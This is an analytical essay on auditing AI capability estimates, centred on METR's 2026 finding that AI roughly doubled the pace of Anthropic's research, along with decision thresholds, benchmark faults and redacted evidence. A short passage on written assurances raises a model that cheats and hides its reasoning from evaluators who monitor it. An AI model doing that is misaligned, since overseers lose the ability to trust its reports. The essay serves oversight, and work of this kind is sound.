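A significance test makes it hard to announce an effect that isn't there. OpenAI pointed out in its GPT-4 study that for dangerous capabilities, missing a real effect may be much more costly. A simple decision rule takes both costs into account. Treat a model as having crossed a threshold if

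p > F / (F + M)

where p is the probability that it has crossed, F is the cost of a false alarm and M is the cost of a miss. If a miss costs nine times as much as a false alarm, the rule calls for precautions once p exceeds 10%. If it costs four times as much, the cut-off is 20%.

Suppose the threshold is a doubling of novices' success on a typical laboratory task. If the uncertainty in Hong and colleagues' estimate of 1.42 follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, there is about a 13% chance that the true figure is above 2. Although the trial found no significant effect on its main outcome, that chance is high enough to justify precautions under the first set of assumptions about how harmful each mistake is, but not under the second. More careful statistics can't settle which assumptions are right. False alarms do harm too, because safeguards can stop biologists from getting help and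 security teams from finding flaws in their own systems.

Developers sometimes apply stricter safeguards as a precaution because they can't rule out that a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic did so in May 2025 when it released Claude Opus 4. To overturn such a decision, an auditor would need evidence that meaningful uplift is unlikely, because the developer has already said that the evidence of danger is inconclusive. Hong and colleagues' trial provides evidence against meaningful uplift from mid-2025 models only if "meaningful" means more than about 2.6 times.

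The precaution also depends on the developer recognizing its uncertainty, which a test with a tight token limit can hide.

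## How fast is AI speeding up AI research, and which measurements does the answer rest on?

AI systems that help build their successors could bring dangerous abilities before anyone is prepared for them. Anthropic's safety policy addresses this risk with a threshold for "dramatic acceleration", and the argument over whether the company has crossed it centres on a factor of two.

In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI had significantly sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite, with a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also found it plausible that the true factor was above two. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of the company's leading indicators implied a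 factor of 1.97.

No measurement of research speed is precise enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2, so "not yet" was too confident. METR said the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

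### METR's investigation at Anthropic

METR based that review on an eleven-week investigation at Anthropic, from 12 August to 29 October, and published its findings on 5 November. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took about two and a half full-time staff. METR interviewed about 15 employees and examined benchmark scores for unreleased models, training compute (the computing power used to train models), headcount, code output and internal surveys. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of Anthropic's models.

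The central measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. METR estimates that since October 2025 the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. After weighing all the evidence, most METR staff on the project judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though they wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. They attribute perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

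Anthropic had published lower figures shortly before, in the system cards for its new models. According to thezvi, the Opus 5.5 card in September gave a speed-up of at least 1.5, and the Haiku 5.5 card gave about 1.7. The 1.5 figure is a lower bound, so it doesn't conflict with 1.9. The 1.7 figure excludes the newest unreleased models.

METR's own evaluation of Opus 5.5 doesn't settle the question either. METR (2026) set out to assess two claims: that using the model would now dramatically accelerate research at Anthropic, and that AI had already done so while the company was developing the model. It did not try to verify compliance with any particular threshold. An index of finished models can provide evidence only for the second claim.

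### A ratio of two slopes

METR's factor of 1.9 is a fraction:

acceleration = index points per year since October 2025 / index points per year before

dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, a series of forum posts, reads the recent slope off METR's chart as about 29 points a year. Dividing by 1.9 gives about 15 for the earlier period. These slopes have large consequences for forecasts. According to Naam, in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, about five points on Epoch's index have corresponded to one doubling of METR's 80% time horizon. If the same holds for Anthropic's version, horizons doubled every four months before October 2025 and have doubled every two months since.

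The ratio's denominator depends on the baseline period. For example, if Anthropic's models had gained 12 points in the first year of a two-year baseline and 18 in the second, a recent gain of 29 points would be 1.9 times the average of the two years, but 1.6 times the second year's gain and 2.4 times the first's. METR acknowledges that Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the ratio too high.

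METR's estimate falls to 1.4 when it includes models from other developers. Bot Mutiny relays two possible explanations from METR: Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its progress, or its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. Naam adds that much of Anthropic's acceleration came from catching up with the leaders. A company that starts behind can improve faster than the field without speeding up the field, so 1.4 may be the better estimate for the frontier as a whole. But 1.4 could be too low, because METR presumably had no unreleased models from the other companies.

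The numerator covers only one year, so the latest models influence it heavily. Three of them, codenamed Models 2, 3 and 4, finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*. If seven models released at two-month intervals all lie on a line that rises 26 points a year, and the baseline is 15 points a year, the ratio is 1.7. Raising only the last model's score by five points steepens the best-fitting line to 29 points a year and increases the ratio to 1.9.

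METR is right to include unreleased models, since the question is how fast the company is progressing, not when it releases its models. An auditor would still want to know how METR dated each model. If it dated older models by their release and newer ones by the end of training, progress would look faster than it was. At 29 points a year, dating a model three months earlier is equivalent to raising its score by about seven points.

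The estimate also depends on the shape of the fitted line. METR's line changes slope in October 2025. dprkay allowed for both a change of slope and a one-off jump at Claude Mythos Preview, and found that the later slope was 1.63 times the earlier one, or 1.69 times with the change placed ten weeks later. A one-off jump, for instance from a switch to larger models, adds to last year's gain but needn't happen again next year. The reanalysis is rough because dprkay had an AI model redraw METR's published chart. It suggests that a factor of two may describe the autumn of 2026 better than the year as a whole, for which dprkay favours about 1.5.

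Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR's estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed. The bottom of that range is well below METR's 95% interval, presumably because the interval covers only the uncertainty within the main analysis. In its own tests for acceleration, Epoch AI addresses the same problem by selecting the data points in four ways and fitting eight curves to each selection. One of the four fills in the days between record-setting releases with a sloping line, because otherwise a company that releases models more often can appear to be progressing faster.

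If the main interval is read as a probability range for the true ratio, the chance that the ratio exceeds 2 is between 40% and 55%, depending on the assumed distribution. Under the decision rule for weighing false alarms against misses, that chance justifies precautions if a miss is even moderately worse than a false alarm. With a central estimate of 1.7 and the same relative uncertainty, the chance would be about 20%, and a miss would have to be at least four times as bad as a false alarm to justify precautions. The dispute over 1.7 and 1.9 therefore matters more under this rule than it would if Anthropic simply compared its best guess with 2, since both figures are below 2.

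The index is also slow to show an acceleration. Three months after the growth rate rose from 15 points a year to 29, scores would be only 3.5 points above the old trend, which could easily be mistaken for the effect of one unusually good model.

### How much of the acceleration is due to AI?

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. Its interviews and surveys were consistent with AI having doubled the pace of progress, and it believes AI's contribution has grown over time. But it thinks other causes contributed a lot in late 2025. The 80% figure is a guess informed by evidence that Anthropic mostly redacted, so outsiders can't recompute it.

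In Naam's summary of work by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration, and they leave open how much of the gain came from AI.

This conflicts with METR's view less than it seems to, because METR is confident about training compute, which is only one input. That leaves room for more researchers, more computing power for experiments or better data. dprkay notes that 2 of the 11 researchers quoted in METR's report mentioned hiring, and one of them called it the biggest factor. Another researcher preferred an explanation that Anthropic redacted, leaving only the words "non-AI factor".

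Growth in an input doesn't by itself explain an acceleration. If Anthropic's research staff had grown by 50% every year since 2023, the trend before the acceleration would already include the effect of that growth. Hiring can explain the change only if staff numbers started to grow faster than before, or if additional researchers became more useful. One analyst may count spending on AI agents as a rising input, while another counts the same spending as help from AI.

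Whether Anthropic has crossed a threshold of two could depend on how much of the speedup is attributed to AI. With an overall factor of 1.9, the pace of progress has increased by 0.9 times the old pace. If AI caused 80% of that increase, AI alone raised the pace by a factor of 1.72. If it caused half, the factor is 1.45. Naam describes Anthropic's threshold as the point at which AI doubles its pace of progress, and on that reading these lower factors should be compared with 2.

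In METR's favour, its team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration, according to thezvi, so it probably didn't go looking for one. METR also found no bottleneck likely to stop further progress within 12 months, but it isn't confident about this because its understanding of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as it got more detailed information.

### Estimates by employees

Anthropic's staff gave much higher estimates in informal Slack polls, where they said the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive on average. That was double what they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier, according to the Indian Express. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence. Infobae reports that people had put little effort into their answers, and a speed-up for one person isn't the same as a speed-up for the whole company.

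The second objection is easy to put into numbers. Research needs computing power for experiments as well as people. A common way for economists to model this is

pace of research = labour^a × compute^(1−a)

where a, between 0 and 1, describes how much depends on labour. If staff become 12 times as productive and compute for experiments doesn't change, the pace rises by 12^a. That equals 2 if a is about 0.28 and 3.5 if a is 0.5. So employees could be right about themselves while the company moves only twice as fast, but only if extra labour does fairly little for research.

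*If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a post by the AI safety organization Redwood Research, examines an earlier claim that Mythos had quadrupled the productivity of Anthropic's employees. The post takes this to mean that the company would be just as happy with no AI and technical staff who did four hours' work in every hour, including meetings, thinking and writing as well as coding. It calls a gain of that size very unlikely. It's more likely that the employees overestimated the gain, since someone answering a quick poll may be thinking only of the tasks that AI does well.

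Even exaggerated answers could reveal a trend if people always exaggerated by the same factor. Earlier answers were lower. The forum user wunan cites a system card in which heavy users reported a median speed-up of 2x and a mean above 3x. But a median from a survey isn't comparable to an average from a Slack poll, and people may exaggerate more if they become more enthusiastic as models improve.

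More formal surveys have also had problems. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report, which argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models posed very little risk of catastrophe from automated research. METR found that the report's staff survey provided little evidence because of its small sample, coarse answer options and framing. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed with the report's conclusion, based on its own tests of the model and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field.

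Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers produced eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they used to, but says this almost certainly overstates the true productivity gain. Kwa (2026) used the figure to estimate the effect on research. He assumed that each line is as good and as concise as before, and found that coding agents alone more than double a researcher's effective output in every standard economic model he tried, though others at METR disagree.

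The formula above illustrates the argument if code replaces labour and a researcher's other work replaces compute. If a is one third, eight times as much code doubles research output, because 8^(1/3) = 2. This result depends heavily on the assumption that AI writes code as concisely as people do. If AI needs twice as many lines for the same job, the real increase in code is fourfold and research output rises by a factor of only 1.6. This is plausible, since maintainers in METR's study of AI-written patches complained about verbose code.

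### Trials with software developers

Randomized trials avoid self-reports by timing people with and without AI. METR ran one in 2025 with experienced open-source developers and found that early-2025 AI models slowed them down. The developers' own estimates of their speed-up were unreliable and tended to be too high. This is the main reason to distrust the Slack polls, although AI has improved a great deal since the trial.

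METR started a second trial in August 2025, with 10 developers from the first trial and 47 new ones from a wider range of projects (METR, 2026). The results suggested that newer models do speed developers up, but METR considers its estimate of the size of the effect unreliable. Many developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. Others kept out tasks that they expected AI to make much faster (METR, *Progress Report*, 2026).

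To see how strong this selection can be, suppose ten tasks take an hour each without AI. With AI, five take 50 minutes each and five take 20. The total falls from 600 minutes to 350, a speed-up of 1.7. If the developers withhold the five tasks that benefit most, the trial measures a speed-up of 1.2.

METR's *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* adds that cutting developers' pay from $150 to $50 an hour also affected who took part. Some developers run several agents at once, so the time they spend on any one task is hard to define. METR thinks the true speed-up was larger than its data suggest and is redesigning the study. These problems make the trial much less useful just as the effect has become large enough to matter, and the trial never measured AI research at a frontier company.

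### OpenAI's research tasks

OpenAI's October data, which come from actual work, show success rates of 46% on two-to-four-hour tasks and 35% on four-to-eight-hour tasks. These rates look low beside METR's horizons. Naam calculates an 80% horizon of 16 minutes for OpenAI, and Google's data imply about nine minutes. He finds that the models' scores on Epoch's index would predict horizons 33 times as long for OpenAI and 41 times as long for Google.

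The two success rates allow a rough check. If each range of task lengths is represented by its midpoint on a logarithmic scale, the log-odds of success fall by 0.46 each time task length doubles. The resulting curve crosses 50% at a little over two hours and 80% at about 16 minutes. The agreement with Naam's figure is partly luck, because his includes an adjustment and the curve is extrapolated to tasks much shorter than those that determine it. But the curve shows that OpenAI's agents fall short mostly at high success rates.

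The gap is smaller at 50% success. Naam cites an estimate by Benjamin Todd, founder of the careers organization 80,000 Hours, that the best available models can complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. His estimate is presumably for 50% success, since Naam's own comparison implies only about nine hours at 80%. It is about 14 to 18 times OpenAI's two hours. The 5- to 18-fold difference between contractors' and maintainers' times could explain the whole gap, but only if the true factor is near the top of that range. Naam recognizes this problem but assumes a factor of at most ten.

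The 80% figures are more sensitive to failures caused by ambiguous or impossible tasks, or by broken tools. If 10% of tasks are hopeless for these reasons, an observed success rate of 80% means the agent succeeded on 89% of the rest. With a typical slope of 0.6, the 80% horizon on those remaining tasks would be 2.2 times the observed one, or five times if 15% are hopeless. Naam lengthened OpenAI's horizon to allow for these failures, and says the uncertainty doesn't change his overall conclusions. That seems fair for the claim that a gap exists, but less so for the gap's exact size.

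His stronger claim is that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations from METR's chart predicted. A constant difference between two ways of timing people can't explain the slower growth.

A change in the tasks might hide progress in OpenAI's data. METR gives every model the same suite, whereas OpenAI's researchers choose which tasks to delegate, and they are likely to choose harder ones as agents improve. For example, they might at first delegate only the easier half of their two-to-four-hour tasks, with a success rate of 45%. If agents later succeed on 70% of those, the researchers may start delegating the harder half as well, where the success rate is 22%. The overall rate would then be 46%, only one percentage point higher, despite the large improvement on the easier tasks. Running an older model on a sample of the newer tasks would show whether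 this is happening. Until someone does that, Naam's evidence on the trend deserves some weight, but it can't establish that real-world progress is slow.

### Do these measurements conflict?

METR's index measures how quickly new models improve, while OpenAI's success rates measure how often an agent finishes a task. An agent that fails half the time can still save a lot of work. If a researcher needs 20 minutes to explain a three-hour task and check the result, and the agent succeeds 46% of the time, the expected time is 20 + 0.54 × 180, or 117 minutes, a speed-up of about 1.5 times even if failed attempts are worthless. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people and less through fully autonomous work. OpenAI's success rates are therefore compatible with a speed-up approaching METR's factor of two.

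The index could still overstate the acceleration. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR warns the acceleration may be limited to tasks that a program or a language model can grade. Developers can also train their models most easily on those tasks. If AI-assisted research mostly improves scores on them, the index will rise faster than the models' usefulness for open-ended research, and the next round of acceleration will be weaker than the index implies. METR's newer tests include more open-ended work for this reason, though Kinniment and colleagues say in their title that research abilities are "getting harder to measure".

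Naam's comparison also spans two companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, which have different models, staff and ways of working. He uses little data from Anthropic because it hasn't published success rates as detailed as OpenAI's. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish agrees with METR that AI is speeding up the company's research, but says it's hard to tell exactly how much. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he promised that the company would soon publish its own analysis, including where it stands against its safety policy. Monthly success rates on Anthropic's own research tasks would let readers compare both kinds of evidence within one company.

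## What must be disclosed before outsiders can audit an estimate?

How much outsiders can check depends on what a publisher releases besides the headline figure. They can sometimes spot a serious mistake from a chart alone, but can rarely tell what caused it. They need the tasks themselves to find a faulty answer key, and access to the company to check a claim about its research speed.

### Recovering data from a chart

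The best example of an audit with almost no access concerns the "Chinchilla" scaling law, a rule for spending a fixed training budget. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 language models and concluded that a model's size and the amount of text it trains on should grow at the same rate. They reached this result by three methods. The third fits the formula

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

where L is the training loss, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), D is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are constants to estimate. The best model size then grows in proportion to the training budget raised to the power a = β / (α + β). If a is 0.5, size and text should grow equally.

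In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) tested the third method on data they took from one of the original charts. They converted the chart to a format that lists every dot's position and colour. Each dot's position gave a model's size and training compute, and its colour gave the model's loss, accurate to about 0.01. They recovered 245 dots and excluded five as outliers.

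Hoffmann and colleagues estimated that *a* was between 0.454 and 0.455. The refit gave 0.513, with an 80% interval about 0.05 wide, or 50 times as wide as theirs. Errors shrink with the square root of the number of runs, so an interval as narrow as theirs would require 2,500 times as many training runs, or 600,000. Hoffmann and colleagues had probably done fewer than 500.

The estimate itself was also off. For a compute budget 100 times larger, the original value of *a* implies a model 8 times as large trained on 12 times as much text, while the refit implies a model 11 times as large trained on 9 times as much text. At Chinchilla's scale, the original constants imply about 70 tokens per parameter. The refit implies about 20, which agrees with the other two methods and with how Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla.

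After publishing a first version, Besiroglu and colleagues identified two main causes. First, the original paper rounded β to 0.28. Comments in its source files give 0.2849, and that difference alone inflates the formula's last term by about 13% for a typical data set. Second, as one of its lead authors explained, the fitting program averaged the errors over the data points instead of summing them, which made it stop searching too early. It also stopped early each time it refitted resampled data to compute the intervals, so the constants barely moved from their starting values and the intervals came out very narrow.

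The audit therefore corrected one method without changing the headline finding. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) later perturbed the original methods in various ways and also found the guidance robust. But if the code had been available, anyone could have found the early stopping without waiting for an author to explain it. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of over 50 papers on scaling laws, finds that such papers often omit details needed for replication, and offers a checklist for reporting them.

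### Tables and single runs

With a table of scores, an auditor doesn't have to estimate the scores from dots on a chart. The auditor can refit a trend from a different starting date or without one of the systems, and can calculate how far a known share of faulty items could move a score. The table usually isn't enough to tell whether one system is really better than another.

Suppose two systems score 70% and 74% on the same 500 tasks. From the totals alone, an outsider would estimate the standard error of the difference at about 2.8 points, so the lead could easily be luck. Task-by-task results might show that the systems differ on only 40 tasks, of which the leader won 30. The standard error is then about 1.3 points, and the lead is unlikely to be luck. If they differ on 200 tasks, of which the leader won 110, the standard error is still about 2.8 points.

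METR goes further and publishes the raw data and analysis code for its time-horizon chart. This has allowed outsiders to change the shape of the difficulty curve (Nguyen and Fithian), compare four shapes of growth (Moss), let the human times vary (ErnestScribbler) and calibrate other benchmarks against METR's tasks (Liu and colleagues). Some of this work would have been impossible with averages alone. A pass rate averaged over the whole suite, for instance, doesn't show how often a system's repeated runs on one task agree.

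Few headline estimates in AI come with this much data, and METR has received a lot of criticism as a result. The amount of criticism is not evidence that its chart is less reliable than estimates nobody can check.

### The human attempts

The public data did not settle whether METR had timed stronger engineers on harder tasks, and ErnestScribbler had to ask METR for more. To test this, an auditor needs to know which attempts came from the same person. The simplest model would be

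log₂(time) = length of the task + slowness of the person + chance

Suppose engineer A takes two hours on a task that engineer B finishes in one. Only A attempts a second task, and takes eight hours. B would probably have needed about four, so the recorded time partly reflects who did the task. With about four attempts per engineer, an auditor could only roughly estimate each engineer's speed. But the auditor only needs to know whether the faster engineers tended to get the longer tasks, and 140 engineers might be enough for that if their tasks overlap.

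The records could identify each baseliner by a code number instead of a name. But METR recruited many of its baseliners through its employees' contacts, so it would have to make sure that colleagues couldn't recognize each other from the records.

Failed attempts are harder to interpret, because an auditor can't tell from a time and a "fail" how close someone was to finishing. The auditor would need the submitted work, and preferably a log of what the person did, to decide which failures should raise the estimate of how long a task takes a human.

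### Open tasks and secret tasks

Outsiders can audit answer keys and tests only if they can see them. FutureHouse could audit Humanity's Last Exam, and OpenZeppelin could audit EVMbench, because the questions and answers were available. Epoch AI corrected or dropped 42% of the problems in FrontierMath after finding faults itself. Outsiders would have had little chance of finding those faults because most of FrontierMath is unpublished.

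Publishing a benchmark also has a drawback, as the memorized fixes from SWE-bench Verified show. Outsiders can audit the benchmark more easily, but the audit is less useful because later models may have trained on the answers. Test owners can reduce this conflict in several ways but can't eliminate it.

A test's developer can publish part of the test and hold back the rest. If the public part is a random sample, auditors can use its faults to estimate how many the rest contains. Prompts and solutions are public for 34 of METR's 228 tasks, or about 15%, but these aren't a random sample. They include all five RE-Bench tasks, which are among the longest and had an unusually large effect on the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6. If an outside auditor instead drew 34 tasks at random and found no faults in them, it could be 95% confident that fewer than about 8% of all the tasks were faulty. METR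 would then have to replace the tasks the auditor drew.

The owner of the tasks can also release them after a delay. At the time of testing, the owner can publish a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the task files that would change if anyone altered them. When the tasks come out, anyone can use the hash to confirm that they are the ones used to test the systems. The audit comes too late for the first system release decisions that relied on the score, but it can still correct the trend. METR would probably lose little by doing this, at least for short tasks that every new system passes. It would have to release whole families of tasks together, because publishing one task could reveal too much about the others in its family.

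The owner can disclose even less by publishing only item statistics. For each task, these give every system's pass rate, the time humans took and the number of people timed, but not the task's text. If weak systems pass a task 60% of the time and strong ones 10%, auditors have reason to check the answer key. But when every system fails a task, auditors can't tell from the statistics whether it is hard or broken, and these tasks matter most on the newest benchmarks.

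The remaining option is to show the secret tasks to a few trusted reviewers. Reviewers can miss a lot, as they did in FrontierMath's first spot check, and every additional copy of a test has to be protected. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its API keys, which gave access to public models, and later probed its publicly accessible systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

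### Access inside a company

Estimates of how fast a company's research is moving rely on trade secrets, and trusted reviewers are the only outsiders likely to see them. METR's investigation of Anthropic is the most thorough case so far. According to the passages that thezvi quotes, METR's access included records of algorithmic efficiency and spending on AI agents, as well as internal documents about autonomous research.

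Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the published version, but METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether any findings depended significantly on what was missing. METR disclosed both. It could publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, but the full report ran to about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic also removed METR's detailed description of the data it had seen and its analysis of possible bottlenecks. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* adds that the redactions limited how METR could communicate more detailed estimates of the acceleration. METR did publish a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

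In the German version of its report on uncutnews.ch, METR acknowledges that much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations, and that the public has to rely on METR's judgment far more than would be ideal. Readers can't check its finding that no bottleneck is in sight, for example. The benchmark trend is the main thing they can check, and dprkay did so by recovering the points from a chart, much as Besiroglu and colleagues had done.

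Readers also have to trust that METR saw what it needed. The 15 or so interviews left out particularly sensitive topics, and Anthropic withheld some relevant information in what METR calls a small number of cases. Two Anthropic researchers spent substantial time collecting data, doing analysis and giving METR feedback. Working with them was sensible, because METR believes they know more about measuring the acceleration than anyone else at Anthropic, but it also meant that the company under review helped choose and interpret the evidence.

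Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced by ETV Bharat, he argues that revealing exactly what drives the speed-up would be commercially damaging and might show others how to go faster, which would increase the risks that worry METR. That is a good reason to hide which techniques worked, but a weaker one to hide coarse totals. A range for yearly growth in research staff, for example, would help outsiders judge how much of the acceleration came from hiring, and it's hard to see how a rival could use it to train a better model.

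Redactions sometimes matter less. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, apart from explicitly noted exceptions. Readers can therefore treat the public text as nearly the whole argument.

A reviewer can also compare a company's public and private accounts. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic gave METR its report both with and without redactions. For METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR had a version with five passages missing from the public one, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. This kind of access let METR report that Anthropic's private August estimate was closer to a factor of two than the public wording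 implied.

### Who controls what reviewers publish?

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in September that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI agreed days later. But *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters investigation carried by The Indian Express, cites two unnamed people who said that, as of 5 October, both companies were still seeking strict control over publications. Anthropic said this didn't accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval rights over the full text of reports. Reuters also saw a contract that can stop an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent.

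Ten days later, Anthropic announced better terms for METR. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees now have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk assessment teams, except to customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may dispute in public without revealing the redacted material. McCandlish says the November investigation was separate from this arrangement, so its heavy redactions don't show how the new terms work in practice.

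Other evaluators get less access. Anthropic plans three tiers of access. Evaluators in the lowest tier do narrowly scoped work and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, which is reviewing the biological and chemical chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, is in that tier. Anthropic and OpenAI also choose their reviewers, so an evaluator that expects to be invited back has a reason to avoid conflict even when its contract lets it publish.

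### Written assurances

When METR evaluated GPT-5 before its release in 2025, it used a method that took much less work. It gave OpenAI an "assurance checklist" to answer. METR says the answers increased its confidence that its capability measurements and its monitoring of the model's reasoning were not misleading.

A checklist is useful for facts that outsiders can't easily establish by testing. For example, an evaluator who reads a model's reasoning to catch cheating would want to know whether the developer had trained the model in a way that could teach it to hide that reasoning. The evaluator could learn more about this from one truthful sentence by the developer than from weeks of testing.

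With the checklist, METR had to trust OpenAI's answers. Unlike a vague assurance, a specific written answer at least gives the company something to lose if a leak or later investigation proves it false. In the Anthropic investigation, METR could look at internal data itself, but readers can't see most of what it saw, so they have to trust METR's account.

### What the law adds

The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission the strongest relevant powers. The Commission can demand documents and information from companies that provide general-purpose AI models. If these aren't enough to judge compliance, it can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so, with access through an API or to the source code. It can fine companies that refuse.

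These powers can reach some measurement inputs, such as a developer's own test records. They are poorly suited to obtaining the inputs that METR and Epoch AI hold, because neither sells a general-purpose model. The Commission also has to protect trade secrets, so the public might learn its verdict without seeing the evidence, much as with METR's report.

California's bill AB 1405, as introduced in 2025, would require AI auditors to enrol with a state agency. Enrolment could help people judge whether an auditor is competent and independent, but an enrolled auditor would still need data. Some experts told Reuters that without agreed standards and legislation for independent reviews, AI companies could dictate how outsiders examine their systems. Outsiders can see only the human completion times and answer keys that the organizations that collected them choose to release.

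## When is an audit informative, and how should it be designed?

An audit is informative if at least one plausible finding would change the claim or decision that depends on the estimate. An auditor can often check this before collecting any data, by recalculating the estimate with errors of the size that earlier audits found.

Some estimates are so far from the relevant threshold that many corrections would not change the decision. Suppose a company has promised extra safeguards once a model's 50% time horizon passes one hour, and the published horizon is 12 hours. If all the human times are 2.3 times too long, and a better curve lowers the horizon by another 35%, it is still 3.4 hours. The company must add the safeguards either way, so re-timing the tasks would be a waste of money. The only thing worth checking is whose working time the company meant. If it meant that of employees who know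 the code, and the published times come from outsiders who take 18 times as long, the horizon falls to 40 minutes, which is below the threshold.

METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress has sped up by a factor of 1.9 is a closer case, because its interval contains the threshold of 2. Suppose precautions make sense once the chance of being above 2 exceeds 10%. An audit that could only lower the estimate to 1.7 would not change the decision, since the chance would still be about 20%. If the estimate fell to 1.4, the figure that includes other developers' models, the chance would be about 4%. Checking whether Anthropic's older scores understated its progress would therefore be more useful, since that could bring the estimate close to 1.4.

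An audit also has to be worth its price. If it costs $200,000 and has a 5% chance of reversing a wrong decision, it pays for itself only if the mistake would cost more than $4 million.

Sometimes simple arithmetic shows that an audit is unnecessary. Epoch AI leaves out 16 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified because they don't run reliably on its systems. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, this could change a score by at most 3.2 percentage points. For GPT-5 Mini, the change was 0.1 points. Those 16 tasks need investigating only if a claim depends on a very small difference.

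### A procedure

1. State the claim and what result would overturn it. "Progress sped up in 2024" and "AI will reach one-month tasks by 2029" rest on the same chart, but different errors would overturn them.
2. List the inputs, including the ones the publisher treats as exact.
3. Rank them by uncertainty times effect, meaning how wrong each input could be, multiplied by how much the headline figure moves per unit of error.
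4. Write down the checks and the rule for calling an item "faulty" before looking at any results.
5. Sample passes as well as failures.
6. Hide from the reviewers which system produced each attempt.
7. Mix in items already known to be good.
8. Reproduce the published figure, then recompute it with each correction separately and with all of them together.
9. Publish every variant, including the ones that changed nothing.

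The ranking in step 3 can save a lot of work. One example is the forecast of when AI will go from a 12-hour horizon to a 167-hour one. On METR's new suite, starting the trend in 2019 instead of 2024 delays the date by 14 months. At a four-month doubling time, the delay is about six months if human times drift with task length (g = 0.9), about five months if they are all 2.3 times too long, and two and a half months if the choice of curve lowers the current horizon by 35%. The starting year has the largest effect, but more data won't settle which year to use, so the auditor should report the forecast for both. The budget should then go on timing people at very different task lengths, which would help with both errors in the human times.

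### How many items to check

Suppose an auditor draws 100 items at random from a 500-item benchmark and finds 10 faulty. The best estimate is that 10% of the benchmark is faulty, but the 95% interval runs from roughly 5% to 18%, or about 25 to 90 items. If 18% are faulty, a system that scored 70% could have answered anywhere from 63% to 85% of the valid items correctly. That range is about twice as wide as it would be if 10% were faulty. Halving the width of the interval for the faulty share takes about four times as many items, so on a much larger benchmark, finding 40 faulty items in a random 400 would give an interval of roughly 7% to 13%.

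An auditor can also sample passes and failures separately. Suppose the system passed 350 of the 500 tasks. The auditor re-checks 50 passes and 50 failures, and finds that the grader wrongly accepted 2 and wrongly rejected 8. Scaling these rates to all 500 tasks gives 14 undeserved passes and 24 undeserved failures, so the corrected score is 360, or 72%. Checking only for undeserved failures, as OpenAI mostly did on SWE-bench Verified, would give 75%, and checking only for undeserved passes would give 67%.

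Here too the auditor found 10 grader errors in 100 checks, but failures made up half of the sample and only 30% of the benchmark. Weighting the sample to match the benchmark gives an estimate of 38 errors in 500 tasks, or 7.6% rather than 10%.

Reviewers make mistakes too, and items with a known status show how many. If f is the true share of faulty items, reviewers will call a share

q = f · d + (1 − f) · a

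of the items faulty, where d is the share of real faults they catch and a is the share of good items they wrongly reject. Solving for f gives

f = (q − a) / (d − a)

Suppose reviewers call 10% of a benchmark's items faulty, reject 4% of the known-good items, and catch 80% of the faults that the auditor planted. The true share of faulty items is then about 8%. If they rejected 10% of the known-good items, false alarms could account for the entire finding.

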